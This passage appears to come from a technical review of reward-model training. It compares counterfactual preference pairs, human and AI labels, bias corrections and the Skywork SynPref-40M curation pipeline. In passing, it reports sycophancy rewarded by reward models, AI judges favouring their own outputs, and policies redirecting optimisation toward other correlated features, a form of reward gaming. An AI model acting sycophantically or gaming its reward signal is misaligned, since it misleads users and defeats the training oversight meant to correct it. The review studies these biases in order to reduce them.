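Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list five qualities that matter, such as factuality and relevance. The model then rewrites existing responses to make one quality better or worse, and each rewrite forms a causal pair with its original. To make neutral pairs, the researchers attach two responses to an unrelated prompt and label them a tie.

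In the causal pairs, making an answer clearer or more complete often also changes its length. The neutral pairs compensate for this by placing the same two responses under an unrelated prompt, where their clarity and completeness no longer matter but their lengths still differ. Labelling these pairs as ties trains the reward model to ignore the difference in length.

The team started with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and generated roughly ten times as many causal pairs, plus about one neutral pair for each original. As in the RRM experiment, they kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was uncertain about. The final dataset had roughly 210,000 pairs, about 3.5 times the original number.

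The table gives accuracy in per cent for Bradley–Terry models based on the same Gemma 2 model. The reWordBench test alters RewardBench items in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. The team had to reconstruct the test from its published description.

| Training data | UltraFeedback validation | RewardBench | reWordBench |
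|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.60 | 79.14 | 61.48 |
| RRM | 74.75 | 83.46 | 65.69 |
| Causal and neutral pairs | 74.00 | 85.46 | 69.81 |

Accuracy on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs fell by 0.6 points, much less than the gains of 6 and 8 points on the other tests. Most of the lead over RRM on RewardBench came from safety (84.1% against 73.1%), while RRM did better on difficult chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%). RRM also raised reasoning accuracy here, from 91.2% to 94.4%, so the loss that Liu and colleagues saw does not always occur with their method.

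Training on causal pairs alone gave worse results than any version with neutral pairs. This conflicts with the small effect of ties in the RRM experiment, but that experiment measured the trained policy instead of the reward model's accuracy.

The quality of the rewrites mattered too. The team repeated the experiment with rewrites from a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, using reward models that compare two responses at a time. The gain over the original pairs fell from 12.7 points to 7.9 on reWordBench and from 6.6 to 4.5 on RewardBench.

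In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 preferred the new model's choices to the ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of cases, preferred the ordinary model's in 21.9%, and rated the rest as ties. The safety benefit was smaller. With 32 candidates, attacks on a safety test succeeded 39.4% of the time with the new model and 42.1% with the ordinary one. With two candidates, the rates were 32.2% and 32.8%, so selecting from more responses made the output less safe with either model.

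### Adding a fault to the loser

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They made 100 test pairs for each feature. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote a response with more of the feature, then rewrote the result with less of it. Both responses in a pair are rewrites, so traces of rewriting shouldn't favour either one. Three people judged each pair.

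Four public reward models trained on Skywork data scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models' rate for jargon was close to 50%, so their error was that they barely penalized a feature people disliked.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and added the feature to the rejected response. They then trained the four models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, about 1% the size of the original dataset. For lists and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

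| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

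The models' preference for every feature weakened, but they clearly moved closer to human judgment only on jargon and vagueness. (The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat results on the same pairs before and after training as independent samples.) RewardBench scores hardly changed. Training on 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the average score by about 0.9%.

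The added pairs may have caused the slight increases in disagreement by lowering preferences that were not excessive. The original models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was weaker. A developer should therefore compare the reward model with human judgments before generating conflicting pairs for a feature.

### Asking a teacher which differences matter

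*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation and names a winner instead of scoring each response. An AI teacher, a large Qwen model, lists the differences between the two responses in each pair, with quotations from both. It marks a difference as material if the difference affects factual correctness, reasoning or compliance with an explicit instruction. It treats length and formatting as immaterial unless the prompt specifies them.

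The teacher then turns the material differences into judging criteria without access to the full responses, which makes it harder to invent criteria that favour one response. Finally, it applies the criteria and picks a winner. The team discarded evaluations that contradicted the dataset's label or contained inaccurate quotations, which left about 109,000 pairs. It used 50,000 of these as examples for supervised training.

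The final stage uses reinforcement learning on only 5,000 pairs. The partly trained model first judges each remaining pair eight times, and the team samples the 5,000 from the pairs it judges correctly two to six times. If the model has a 50% chance of judging a pair correctly, the pair passes this filter 93% of the time, but if the chance is 90%, the pair passes only 19% of the time.

The filter suits the training algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same pair and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. The lower limit probably also removes many mislabelled pairs, because a competent model would contradict a wrong label nearly every time.

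During this stage, an attempt that names the wrong winner gets zero reward. If it names the right winner, its reward depends on how well the differences and criteria it gives match the teacher's. The table compares this reward with one that depends only on the winner. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the teacher's.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without matching reasons |
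|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewarded for the winner only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then rewarded for the winner and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

RM-Bench includes pairs in which a subtly wrong response looks more polished than the correct one. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance in the benchmark's hardest setting. Rewarding only the winner raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, as we would expect if the model had learned to rely more on style. The low figure in the last column is less informative because the full method trains the model to match reasons of this kind.

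Chen and colleagues don't test the two-to-six rule against a random choice of pairs, so its contribution is unknown. Their model also scores lower than GPT-4o on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions (89.4% compared with 96.1%), and writing out an evaluation takes more computation than producing a score.

### Unnamed features, imperfect edits and useful length

Conflicting pairs correct only the features that somebody has named. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to automate the naming. A model generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, and the researchers filter out those related to real quality and add the remaining features to losing responses. The method still requires a judgment about which features are unrelated to quality.

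RRM doesn't require a list of features, but it targets only those that don't depend on the prompt. Sycophancy depends on the prompt, because a response can agree with a user's opinion only if it answers that user. So borrowed responses are unlikely to correct it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reducing one bias redirects optimisation towards other features correlated with it. If long answers also tend to contain lists, a policy no longer rewarded for length may produce more lists.

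Edits can change more than the developer intends. For the length test, GPT-4o was told to make a response longer and change nothing else, but in the paper's example it expanded a sentence on the benefits of exercise by adding advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. The theorem in the causal rubrics paper assumes that changing one quality leaves style unaffected, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real rewrites don't achieve this.

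Extra length is sometimes useful, but the human judgments of the length pairs are weak evidence of when. Judging by the reported agreement rate, only about 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority were unanimous. Even if 61% of people preferred the shorter version of every pair, a majority of three judges would favour the longer version in about a third of pairs. The 33.7% figure therefore doesn't establish that length improved the responses in the pairs where the majority favoured the longer version.

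An easy check is to measure accuracy separately on test pairs where the winner is longer and pairs where it is shorter, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the reward model that prefers longer responses scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, while the one that ignores length scores 75% on both. The same paper found that earlier length corrections often raised accuracy on shorter winners but lowered it on longer ones. A reward model that stops relying on length will lose some accuracy on longer winners, but one that does clearly better on shorter winners may have started to penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this over-correction in public reward models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias.

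## Human, AI and mixed labels compared

When one preference dataset trains a better reward model than another, the difference can come from the response pairs or the labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers keep the same pairs and change only who or what picks the better response.

### Changing only the labeller

Early studies claimed that AI feedback could replace human labels completely, especially for chat, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 7*. AI feedback was appealing partly because it was cheaper. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts the cost of labelling nine responses to one prompt at about ¥150 with human annotators and ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5. Later studies covered more than chat and got the best results by sending hard pairs to people and most of the rest to AI.

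An AI judge's agreement with human labels depends heavily on what the developer asks it to do. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B on samples from three human-labelled datasets, with these agreement rates:

| Dataset | Judge compares the two responses | Judge scores each response |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness | 68.1% | 74.3% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 81.6% |

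The comparison figures are averages over both orders of the responses. A judge that always picked the response shown first would score 50%, so position bias may explain part of the difference.

High agreement doesn't guarantee useful training labels. Melikidze and colleagues labelled data with a public reward model that scored higher on RewardBench 2 than their AI judge, and the models they trained got significantly worse.

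The training method also affects how labels compare. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) relabels Anthropic dialogue pairs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, DPO did worse with the probe's labels than with the original 50,000 labels, while the DPO variant IPO did better. The researchers attribute this to DPO's greater sensitivity to label noise.

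### Arena votes relabelled by Gemini

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger relabelling experiment in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They took 155,577 pairs from Arena, a website where people enter prompts and vote between two chatbots' answers, and had Gemini 3 Flash pick the better answer in each pair. Its choice matched the human vote 68.12% of the time.

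Participants in the small ChatGPT retest repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, so the other 32% of Gemini's labels aren't necessarily wrong.

The team trained reward models with 0.5 billion parameters on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, on 110,000 other pairs labelled by Gemini, and on both sets together. They made the Gemini set larger because AI labels are cheaper. They tested the models on the Expert set, which has 547 held-out Arena pairs with human votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts.

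With ordinary training, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, followed by the mixture and then Gemini's labels alone. When the team learned a separate weight for each training pair, the mixture did best, and the loss for the Gemini labels was much closer to that for the human labels. Driss and colleagues plot these losses but don't list the values. With only 547 test pairs, sampling error on an accuracy score would be about ±4 percentage points, so small differences in loss also call for caution.

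The test loss also penalises overconfidence. Suppose 70% of voters prefer one response in a pair. A reward model trained on many votes learns to predict 70%, and its average loss on new votes is 0.61. If Gemini would pick the popular response 95% of the time, a model trained on its labels predicts 95% and has a loss of 0.93. That is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%, even though both models rank the responses correctly. The AI labels may therefore look weak partly because the model's scores are on the wrong scale, which a developer could check by rescaling them using a few human-labelled pairs.

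### Learning a weight for each pair

The learned weights come from a small trusted set of 3,000 other human-labelled Expert pairs. The team multiplies each training pair's loss by an example weight, which starts at 1. They train a reward model, measure its loss on the trusted set, and calculate how that loss would change if each example weight were slightly higher. They then raise the weights whose increase would reduce that loss and lower those whose increase would raise it, with zero as the minimum.

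Suppose a reward model scores responses only on correctness and length, and the winner of the one trusted pair is one unit more correct and one unit shorter than the loser. The table shows three training pairs. "Match" is the training pair's difference on each feature multiplied by the trusted pair's difference on that feature, summed over both features.

| Label | Winner's extra correctness | Winner's extra length | Match | Example weight after one update | After two |
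|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| AI | −1 | +2 | −3 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| AI | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one training step from zero with a learning rate of 1, the reward model has a weight of 0.5 on correctness and 1.5 on length. It therefore scores the trusted winner one point below the loser, for a trusted loss of 1.31. Updating the example weights with a step size of 0.5 mainly reduces the influence of the AI label that favoured a long, incorrect answer. Retraining from zero with the new example weights cuts the trusted loss to 0.74, and a second update cuts it to 0.45. The other AI label keeps its full weight because the method weights each pair by its effect on the trusted loss, regardless of who labelled it.

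The actual calculation must track each example weight's effect through many training steps. To save computation, the team usually divides each training run into ten segments and updates the example weights after each one. They can also replace the separate weights with a rule of 4,609 parameters that predicts each weight from embeddings of the prompt and responses. Weights learned with the small reward model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters. A rule learned on about 45,000 human pairs still helped when the team applied it to the full set of 155,577.

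The weighted models have an advantage in the comparison of labellers, because they use 3,000 trusted human labels that the unweighted models don't. A developer could instead add those labels to the training data. Driss and colleagues compared these two uses on a different target, the STEM set of science, mathematics and coding pairs. At every budget they tried, using 250 STEM pairs to set the example weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. They don't report the same test for the mixture of human and Gemini labels.

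Learned weights had a large effect on the STEM set. Ordinary training on all 155,577 human-labelled pairs gave a test loss of 0.663, only slightly better than guessing. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct winner from 51.5% to 57.3%. They also undid most of the damage from adding 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity.

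In the paper's theory, weighting can remove a bias that extra data leaves in place. The theory uses a simplified linear model in which half the labels are correct and the rest share a small systematic error. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on a few trusted examples leaves some of the error, however much data there is. Choosing the subset that gives the lowest loss on the trusted examples removes the error in the limit.

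The proof requires enough correctly labelled examples to choose from. If an AI judge gives extra credit for length, it can still label pairs of similar length correctly, but a judge that misjudges every legal question leaves no correctly labelled legal pairs to favour. A small trusted set can also be overfitted. In the run with all the human pairs and the Expert target, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but further updates improved the fit only to the trusted set.

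### Keeping only the most influential pairs

A simpler way to use a trusted set is to estimate how much each training pair helps and discard the pairs that don't. Driss and colleagues compared three standard methods for estimating this influence, using the 155,577 human-labelled pairs with STEM as the target.

| Method | Kept pairs won by the shorter response, keeping 10% | Test loss, keeping 10% | Test loss, keeping 90% |
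|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 1.023 | 0.619 |

Learned weights reached 0.578 in the same comparison. Every method did much worse than guessing when only the top 10% of pairs were kept. The paper's audit found that the selected preferences were skewed towards shorter responses, although its main text describes them as skewed towards longer ones. The shorter response won in 39.9% of randomly chosen pairs but in 80.6% of TracIn's top tenth. A reward model trained on that tenth could learn to favour short responses and then make confident errors when a longer one wins.

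The length skew can't fully explain the high losses, because influence functions produced a much smaller skew than TracIn but almost the same loss. The team also repeated each kept pair about ten times to keep the number of training steps the same, which may have made the models overconfident. They don't claim that the length skew caused the high losses.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

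Another approach keeps every AI label and estimates the labeller's average error. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, have an AI judge label N pairs, then collect both human and AI labels for a smaller set of n pairs. The corrected training loss is

average AI-label loss on the N pairs − average over the n pairs of w × (AI-label loss − human-label loss).

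The second average estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss, so subtracting it removes the distortion on average. The factor w is needed when the human-labelled and AI-labelled responses came from different models. If each response in a human-labelled pair is twice as probable under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses as under the model that wrote the pair, w is 2 × 2 = 4.

For example, suppose an AI judge prefers the longer response in 66% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs labelled by both the judge and people, the judge prefers the longer response 68% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is 8 points, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 pairs is 58%.

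The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the 500 human labels alone only if the human and AI labels conflict infrequently enough. The human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points if the labels conflict on 10% of pairs, but 2.5 if they conflict on 32%, as Gemini's did with Arena votes. A developer can avoid that loss of precision by shrinking both AI terms by the same factor. At 32% conflict, however, even the best factor makes the 10,000 AI labels add only as much precision as about 50 extra human labels. Less noisy human labels, such as averages of several votes per pair, would make the correction more precise.

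Xia and colleagues prove a bound on the trained policy's shortfall for DPO. Leaving out constants, the bound is the sum of √(1/N), √(ν/n) and √ν times the error in estimating w, where ν is the rate at which AI and human labels conflict. They assume that the policy can represent the true reward, that rewards are bounded, and that the human-labelled pairs cover the kinds of response that the AI labels cover.

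The coverage assumption is hard to meet for long responses. If every token in two 500-token responses is 1% more probable under one model than the other, w is about 21,000, and that pair can dominate the correction. The factor also adjusts only for differences between responses. If the human sample leaves out a type of prompt, it provides no direct evidence of the judge's errors on those prompts.

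The assumption of bounded rewards also matters in practice. When the two labels conflict, the AI-label loss minus the human-label loss equals the score of the human's choice minus the score of the AI's choice. Training can therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the gap in scores on those pairs. A large model can memorise individual pairs, so a developer who applies the correction to a reward model would probably need early stopping or a penalty on large scores.

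The table gives win rates in per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. For the first two tasks, the team made "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the human labels at random, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In the last column, a small Qwen model acts as the AI judge and a larger one replaces the human annotators.

| Training labels | Summaries | Dialogue | Dialogue, two Qwen labellers |
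|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, no correction | 65.0 | 55.3 | 72.3 |
| Mixed, corrected | 78.8 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| All from the trusted source | 80.4 | 68.0 | 83.7 |

The correction recovers most of the lost performance. But the labels were flipped at random, while the method is meant to remove systematic bias. On close pairs, a label with a 40% chance of being flipped carries 4% of the information in a correct one. The four fifths of the data with noisy labels therefore add about 16% to the information in the trusted fifth. Training on the trusted fifth alone might have worked nearly as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

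The Qwen experiment is more realistic because the errors come from an actual judge, which agreed with the larger model 62.4% of the time. But the larger model also evaluated the results, so the experiment shows that the correction moves the policy towards the trusted labeller's preferences, which people may not share.

### What the labels cost

Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, while an AI label costs less than $0.01. The price per label understates the expense of human data. Lambert describes a small data vendor contract as costing about $500,000 over six weeks, with much of the data from early batches thrown away.

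*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowdworkers for a language annotation task cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples after the researchers excluded unreliable workers. Simple labels cost less, whether they come from humans or models. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label for detecting hate speech in TikTok comments, which take much less time to read than two long answers.

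*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, using an estimate of $1.30 per human sample. Synthetic data gives higher win rates at small budgets. As spending rises, human data catches up on helpfulness but still trails on summaries. These trends hold at human prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per sample. That range is narrow, though, and at $10 per sample human data would need nearly eight times the budget to reach the same win rate.

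At $1.30 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, the 45,000 human labels in the Arena experiment would cost $58,500 and the 110,000 Gemini labels $1,100, although Arena's votes came from its users. The experiment shows that the smaller human set was better, but not that it would be better value for a developer who had to pay for it. AI labels can also make new kinds of pair affordable. West-of-N, for example, raised accuracy somewhat more than doubling a human dataset did in published results.

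### Random error and shared bias

Spending the savings on more AI labels reduces random error but doesn't remove the judge's biases. Suppose people value one unit of length at 0.3 in the linear reward model, while an AI judge values it at 0.5. On pairs that differ only by one unit of length, about 100 human labels, costing about $130, would estimate the true value with a typical error of 0.2. Because the AI judge's bias is also 0.2, the typical error from AI labels would not fall below that, however many were collected.

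A reward model has to learn many features besides length, and the AI judge may have the right standard for most of them. Cheap AI labels are useful for those features, and human labels are best saved for features where the judge's standard is wrong, though these are hard to identify. Lambert cites evidence that AI judges favour their own generations. Arena records which model wrote each response, so a developer could check whether Gemini picks responses from other Gemini models more often than voters do.

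Human labels also have shared biases. Lambert mentions sycophancy and a tendency to judge a response by its opening. A correction based on human labels will reproduce any bias that most annotators share.

Developers can also bring the judge's standard closer to that of human annotators before it labels anything. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pipeline gives its AI judges almost the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight human-labelled example pairs.

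### Rare prompts and whose preferences count

A random sample of human labels contains few examples of rare prompts. About 5.5% of Arena's preference data qualifies as Expert, so 500 randomly chosen human labels would include about 28 Expert pairs. AI judges can label every Expert pair cheaply, but 28 human labels are too few to measure the judges' accuracy very precisely.

*RLTHF* (2025) proposes choosing more carefully which pairs people label. An AI judge labels every pair, a reward model trained on those labels identifies pairs that are probably mislabelled, and people relabel them. The researchers report matching the quality of full human annotation with much less human work. However, a reward model trained on the judge's labels may also learn the judge's biases, in which case it won't flag the affected labels. Relabelling some randomly chosen pairs would help catch these errors.

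Human labels may be more valuable on tasks that current AI judges do badly. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a dataset of responses to images and video, used more than 50 annotators because GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing responses. GPT-4o is now old, so developers should repeat this check with the judge they plan to use.

The choice of labeller also determines whose preferences the reward model learns. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while professional annotators follow a buyer's instructions. Gemini followed the researchers' prompt to consider depth and detail, among other things. With learned weights or a bias correction, the people who label the small trusted set have the most influence on the result, even if they supply only a few per cent of the labels.

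A human-labelled test set gives human training labels an advantage. In the Arena pool, the longer response won in nearly 60% of pairs. A reward model trained on Arena votes can learn this preference and score better on other Arena votes, whether or not the longer answers are better. The Expert test pairs also come from Arena, so the human labels' lead over Gemini's may partly reflect tastes shared by the training and test voters.

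The STEM set would be a more neutral test, because its labels come from specialist annotators and checks of mathematical correctness. Driss and colleagues report the comparison between human and Gemini labels only for the Expert set, so it is unclear whether the human labels would still do better when neither labeller supplied the test labels.

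## Ablations of a large released dataset, SynPref-40M

Skywork AI combined several of these methods in one pipeline. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the team collected 40 million existing comparisons (SynPref-40M), kept 26 million, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on those 26 million. The models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so their results depend mainly on the data and the base models.

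The comparisons came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% contain prompts or responses written by language models. About 73% of the prompts ask for information or help with code. According to AI labels, three quarters of the pairs are objective.

### Retrieving pairs that resemble the model's errors

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models began by describing each pair: the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what a user would want, and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators then verified some of the pairs in a seed dataset of 80,000. Each round had three steps:

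1. The team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified pairs.
2. For each human-verified pair, it retrieved similar unverified pairs, taking more if the reward model had made an error or was unsure.
3. Several AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The team combined repeated votes from each judge, then combined the judges.

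The number of pairs retrieved depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human-labelled winner. If p is 0.5 or less, the rule retrieves 8 pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up.

| Probability given to the correct winner | Pairs retrieved |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 4 |
| 0.5 or less | 8 |

At a probability of 0.7, for example, 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which rounds up to 3. Suppose the reward model gets 750 of 1,000 human-verified pairs right, each with a probability of 0.9, and gets the other 250 wrong. The correct pairs retrieve 750 new pairs and the incorrect ones retrieve 2,000, so 73% of the new pairs resemble a pair the model got wrong.

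The rule measures similarity using the prompt and the description, but not the responses. If the reward model gives a higher score to a confident but false answer about tax law, the rule will find other tax questions with similar criteria, but the responses to those questions may differ from each other in some other way.

Unlike active selection, this rule chooses among pairs that already exist. Skywork's ablations all start from the same random sample of unverified pairs, so they don't show whether the rule beats choosing at random.

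### Keeping pairs that trained models agree with

The second stage used two reward models to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. One was the best model from the first stage, and the other (the human-data model) was trained only on human-verified pairs.

If the best first-stage model gives the labelled winner a probability above 0.5, the pair needs no further annotation. Otherwise, AI judges decide which response is better, again with human examples in the prompt. A second filter keeps a pair only if the human-data model agrees with its original label and either the first-stage model or the judges do too. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labelling.

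The first stage targets pairs that the reward model gets wrong, while the second mostly keeps pairs that it gets right. A wrong label can pass the filter if the reward model makes the same mistake.

Suppose 20% of the public labels are wrong, the filtering model errs on 15% of pairs, and the filter keeps the pairs where the model agrees with the label. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the filter keeps 71% of the pairs and about 4% of the kept labels are wrong. If half of the model's errors fall on mislabelled pairs, it keeps 80% and 9% are wrong. If all of them do, it keeps 95% and 16% are wrong. A filter that discards very few pairs may therefore be making the same mistakes as the labeller.

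Skywork's team checked this by asking people to judge samples of the kept pairs and of pairs whose labels the filter had reversed. The table shows how often people agreed with the final label.

| Reward models used as the filter | Kept labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8B | 69 | 57 |
| Older Skywork model, 27B | 72 | 61 |
| Both older models | 71 | 60 |
| Best first-stage model | 78 | 79 |
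| Human-data model | 84 | 88 |
| Best first-stage and human-data models | 86 | 92 |

Combining the two older models did not help, probably because they came from the same family and made many of the same errors. The human-data model did nearly as well alone as in combination, so most of the filter's accuracy came from human-verified pairs.

If the samples represent the whole dataset, the figures also imply that the original public labels agreed with people on only 59% of pairs. The rate was 86% for the 26 million labels that were kept and 8% for the other 14 million. The overall rate is low enough to cast doubt on whether the samples are representative.

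The team concludes that the filter reduces bias instead of amplifying it. The human check supports this conclusion for label accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much a new reward model can learn from the kept pairs. The final reward models start from ordinary language models, so they can still learn from pairs that the filtering model finds easy. In this respect, the second stage is closer to copying a good reward model's judgments into a new model than to correcting those judgments.

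### What curation added

The team compared versions of the pipeline over all eight rounds of the first stage, using an early, 16-million-pair version of the dataset. The table gives average benchmark scores for selected rounds. In the versions without human guidance, a reward model filtered the pairs and AI judges labelled the rest without human examples.

| Data up to | Uncurated | Curated | Curated, with rejected labels reversed | No human guidance | No human guidance, with rejected labels reversed |
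|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Uncurated pairs helped little in the first stage, and after another 12 million in the second, the reward model was no better than the one trained on the seed data. Curated data kept improving the score, mostly in the second stage, though the team did not run the version without human guidance in that stage.

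That version may also have had some human help, because the team filtered with the best reward-model checkpoint from each round and had used human-verified pairs to choose those checkpoints. If so, the comparison understates the value of the human work.

Reversing the rejected labels added 4 points to the curated data after eight rounds but only 0.3 without human guidance, so the extra pairs alone can't explain the improvement. More likely, reversal works only when most of the rejected labels are wrong. Close pairs carry about 2% of the information in correct labels when the reversed labels are right 57% of the time, as with the older 8B model, and about 71% when they are right 92% of the time.

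In the final series, reversing pairs from the 14 million rejected ones and adding them raised the best 8B model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Skywork released this version as an experiment. It cautions that it did not verify the reversed pool thoroughly and that some rejected pairs may have been useful without being reversed.

More detailed tests cover only the first round, because repeating the whole pipeline would have taken too long:

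- AI curation without human examples added 0.1 points.
- Human curation raised the score 2.3 points above the seed model.
- Putting similar human-labelled pairs in the judges' prompts added 0.9 points.

The last two gains add up to 3.2 points, the same improvement the full method gave in a separate test. The 0.9-point gain therefore probably came on top of human curation, so a few human examples alone probably wouldn't produce the same gain.

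The tiny gain from AI curation may be due more to the judges used than to AI labels in general. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the judges in the early rounds, averaged 70.4 and 70.8 on seven benchmarks. The seed reward model scored 71.0 on a similar set, so it could learn little from their labels. A later group of judges, including newer models with web search, averaged 86.0. Skywork could not afford to test automatic curation at scale with the strongest reasoning models, and stronger ones have since been released.

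### What the annotators did differently

The team also tested what made the human labels useful. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team added each set to the seed data.

| Information available to annotators | Average score | Gain over seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the AI-written description | 72.1 | 1.1 |
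| Full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain both the 0.4-point gain from bare labelling and the difference between the first two rows, but not the full protocol's gain, which is too large.

Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult systems such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, but had to make the final decision themselves. The 3.2-point gain was therefore achieved by people working with AI tools. Unaided people gained 0.4 points and unaided AI judges 0.1, so these two groups barely differed.

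A relabelling test had similar results. AI judges alone matched the verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched them on 81% and 76%. Combining AI judges with human curation and retrieved examples raised agreement to 93% and 84%. But people with AI tools produced the verified labels, so the test favours methods that resemble theirs.

The protocol also selected for clear preferences. Annotators started with pairs labelled objective and uncontroversial in the descriptions, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. This is a form of selection by agreement, though it uses a single annotator's uncertainty instead of a split vote. Skywork's team observes that benchmark pairs also tend to have clear winners. Training on clear pairs may therefore raise benchmark scores more than it helps with the contested choices people face.

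### The cost of the labels and the 290,000-pair result

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for $8,000 to $80,000. The price is well below Lambert's estimate for human comparisons, partly because several authors labelled pairs without pay.

The developers suggest dividing a $50,000 budget between 50,000 human-verified pairs at $0.50 each, 500,000 AI-labelled pairs at $0.05 each, and several million filtered pairs at $0.01 each. The first two items alone would use the whole budget. At these prices, $50,000 could instead cover 50,000 human-verified pairs, 200,000 AI-labelled pairs, and 1.5 million filtered pairs.

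In Skywork's most striking result for a small budget, an 8B reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, beat the previous best open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The model reached that score early in a long training run, so the result shows how quickly it learned from pairs that the complete pipeline had already curated. Someone starting from raw public data would still need the human labels, AI judges and trained reward models to produce 290,000 pairs of that quality.

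Training on all the public datasets together gave an average score of 68.9, below the 69.4 from the best single dataset, a mixture made for the OLMo 2 language model. A dataset of 100,000 Arena votes averaged only 61.7, but it gave the highest score of any public dataset on PPE-P, the human-preference benchmark, whose pairs also come from Arena.

### Contamination and downstream training

A dataset assembled from so many public sources could easily contain benchmark prompts, so Skywork removed every pair that shared a 13-word sequence with one. It later searched the prompts and responses for overlaps as short as five words, used a language model to exclude common phrases, and found no further contamination. Such searches can still miss paraphrased prompts.

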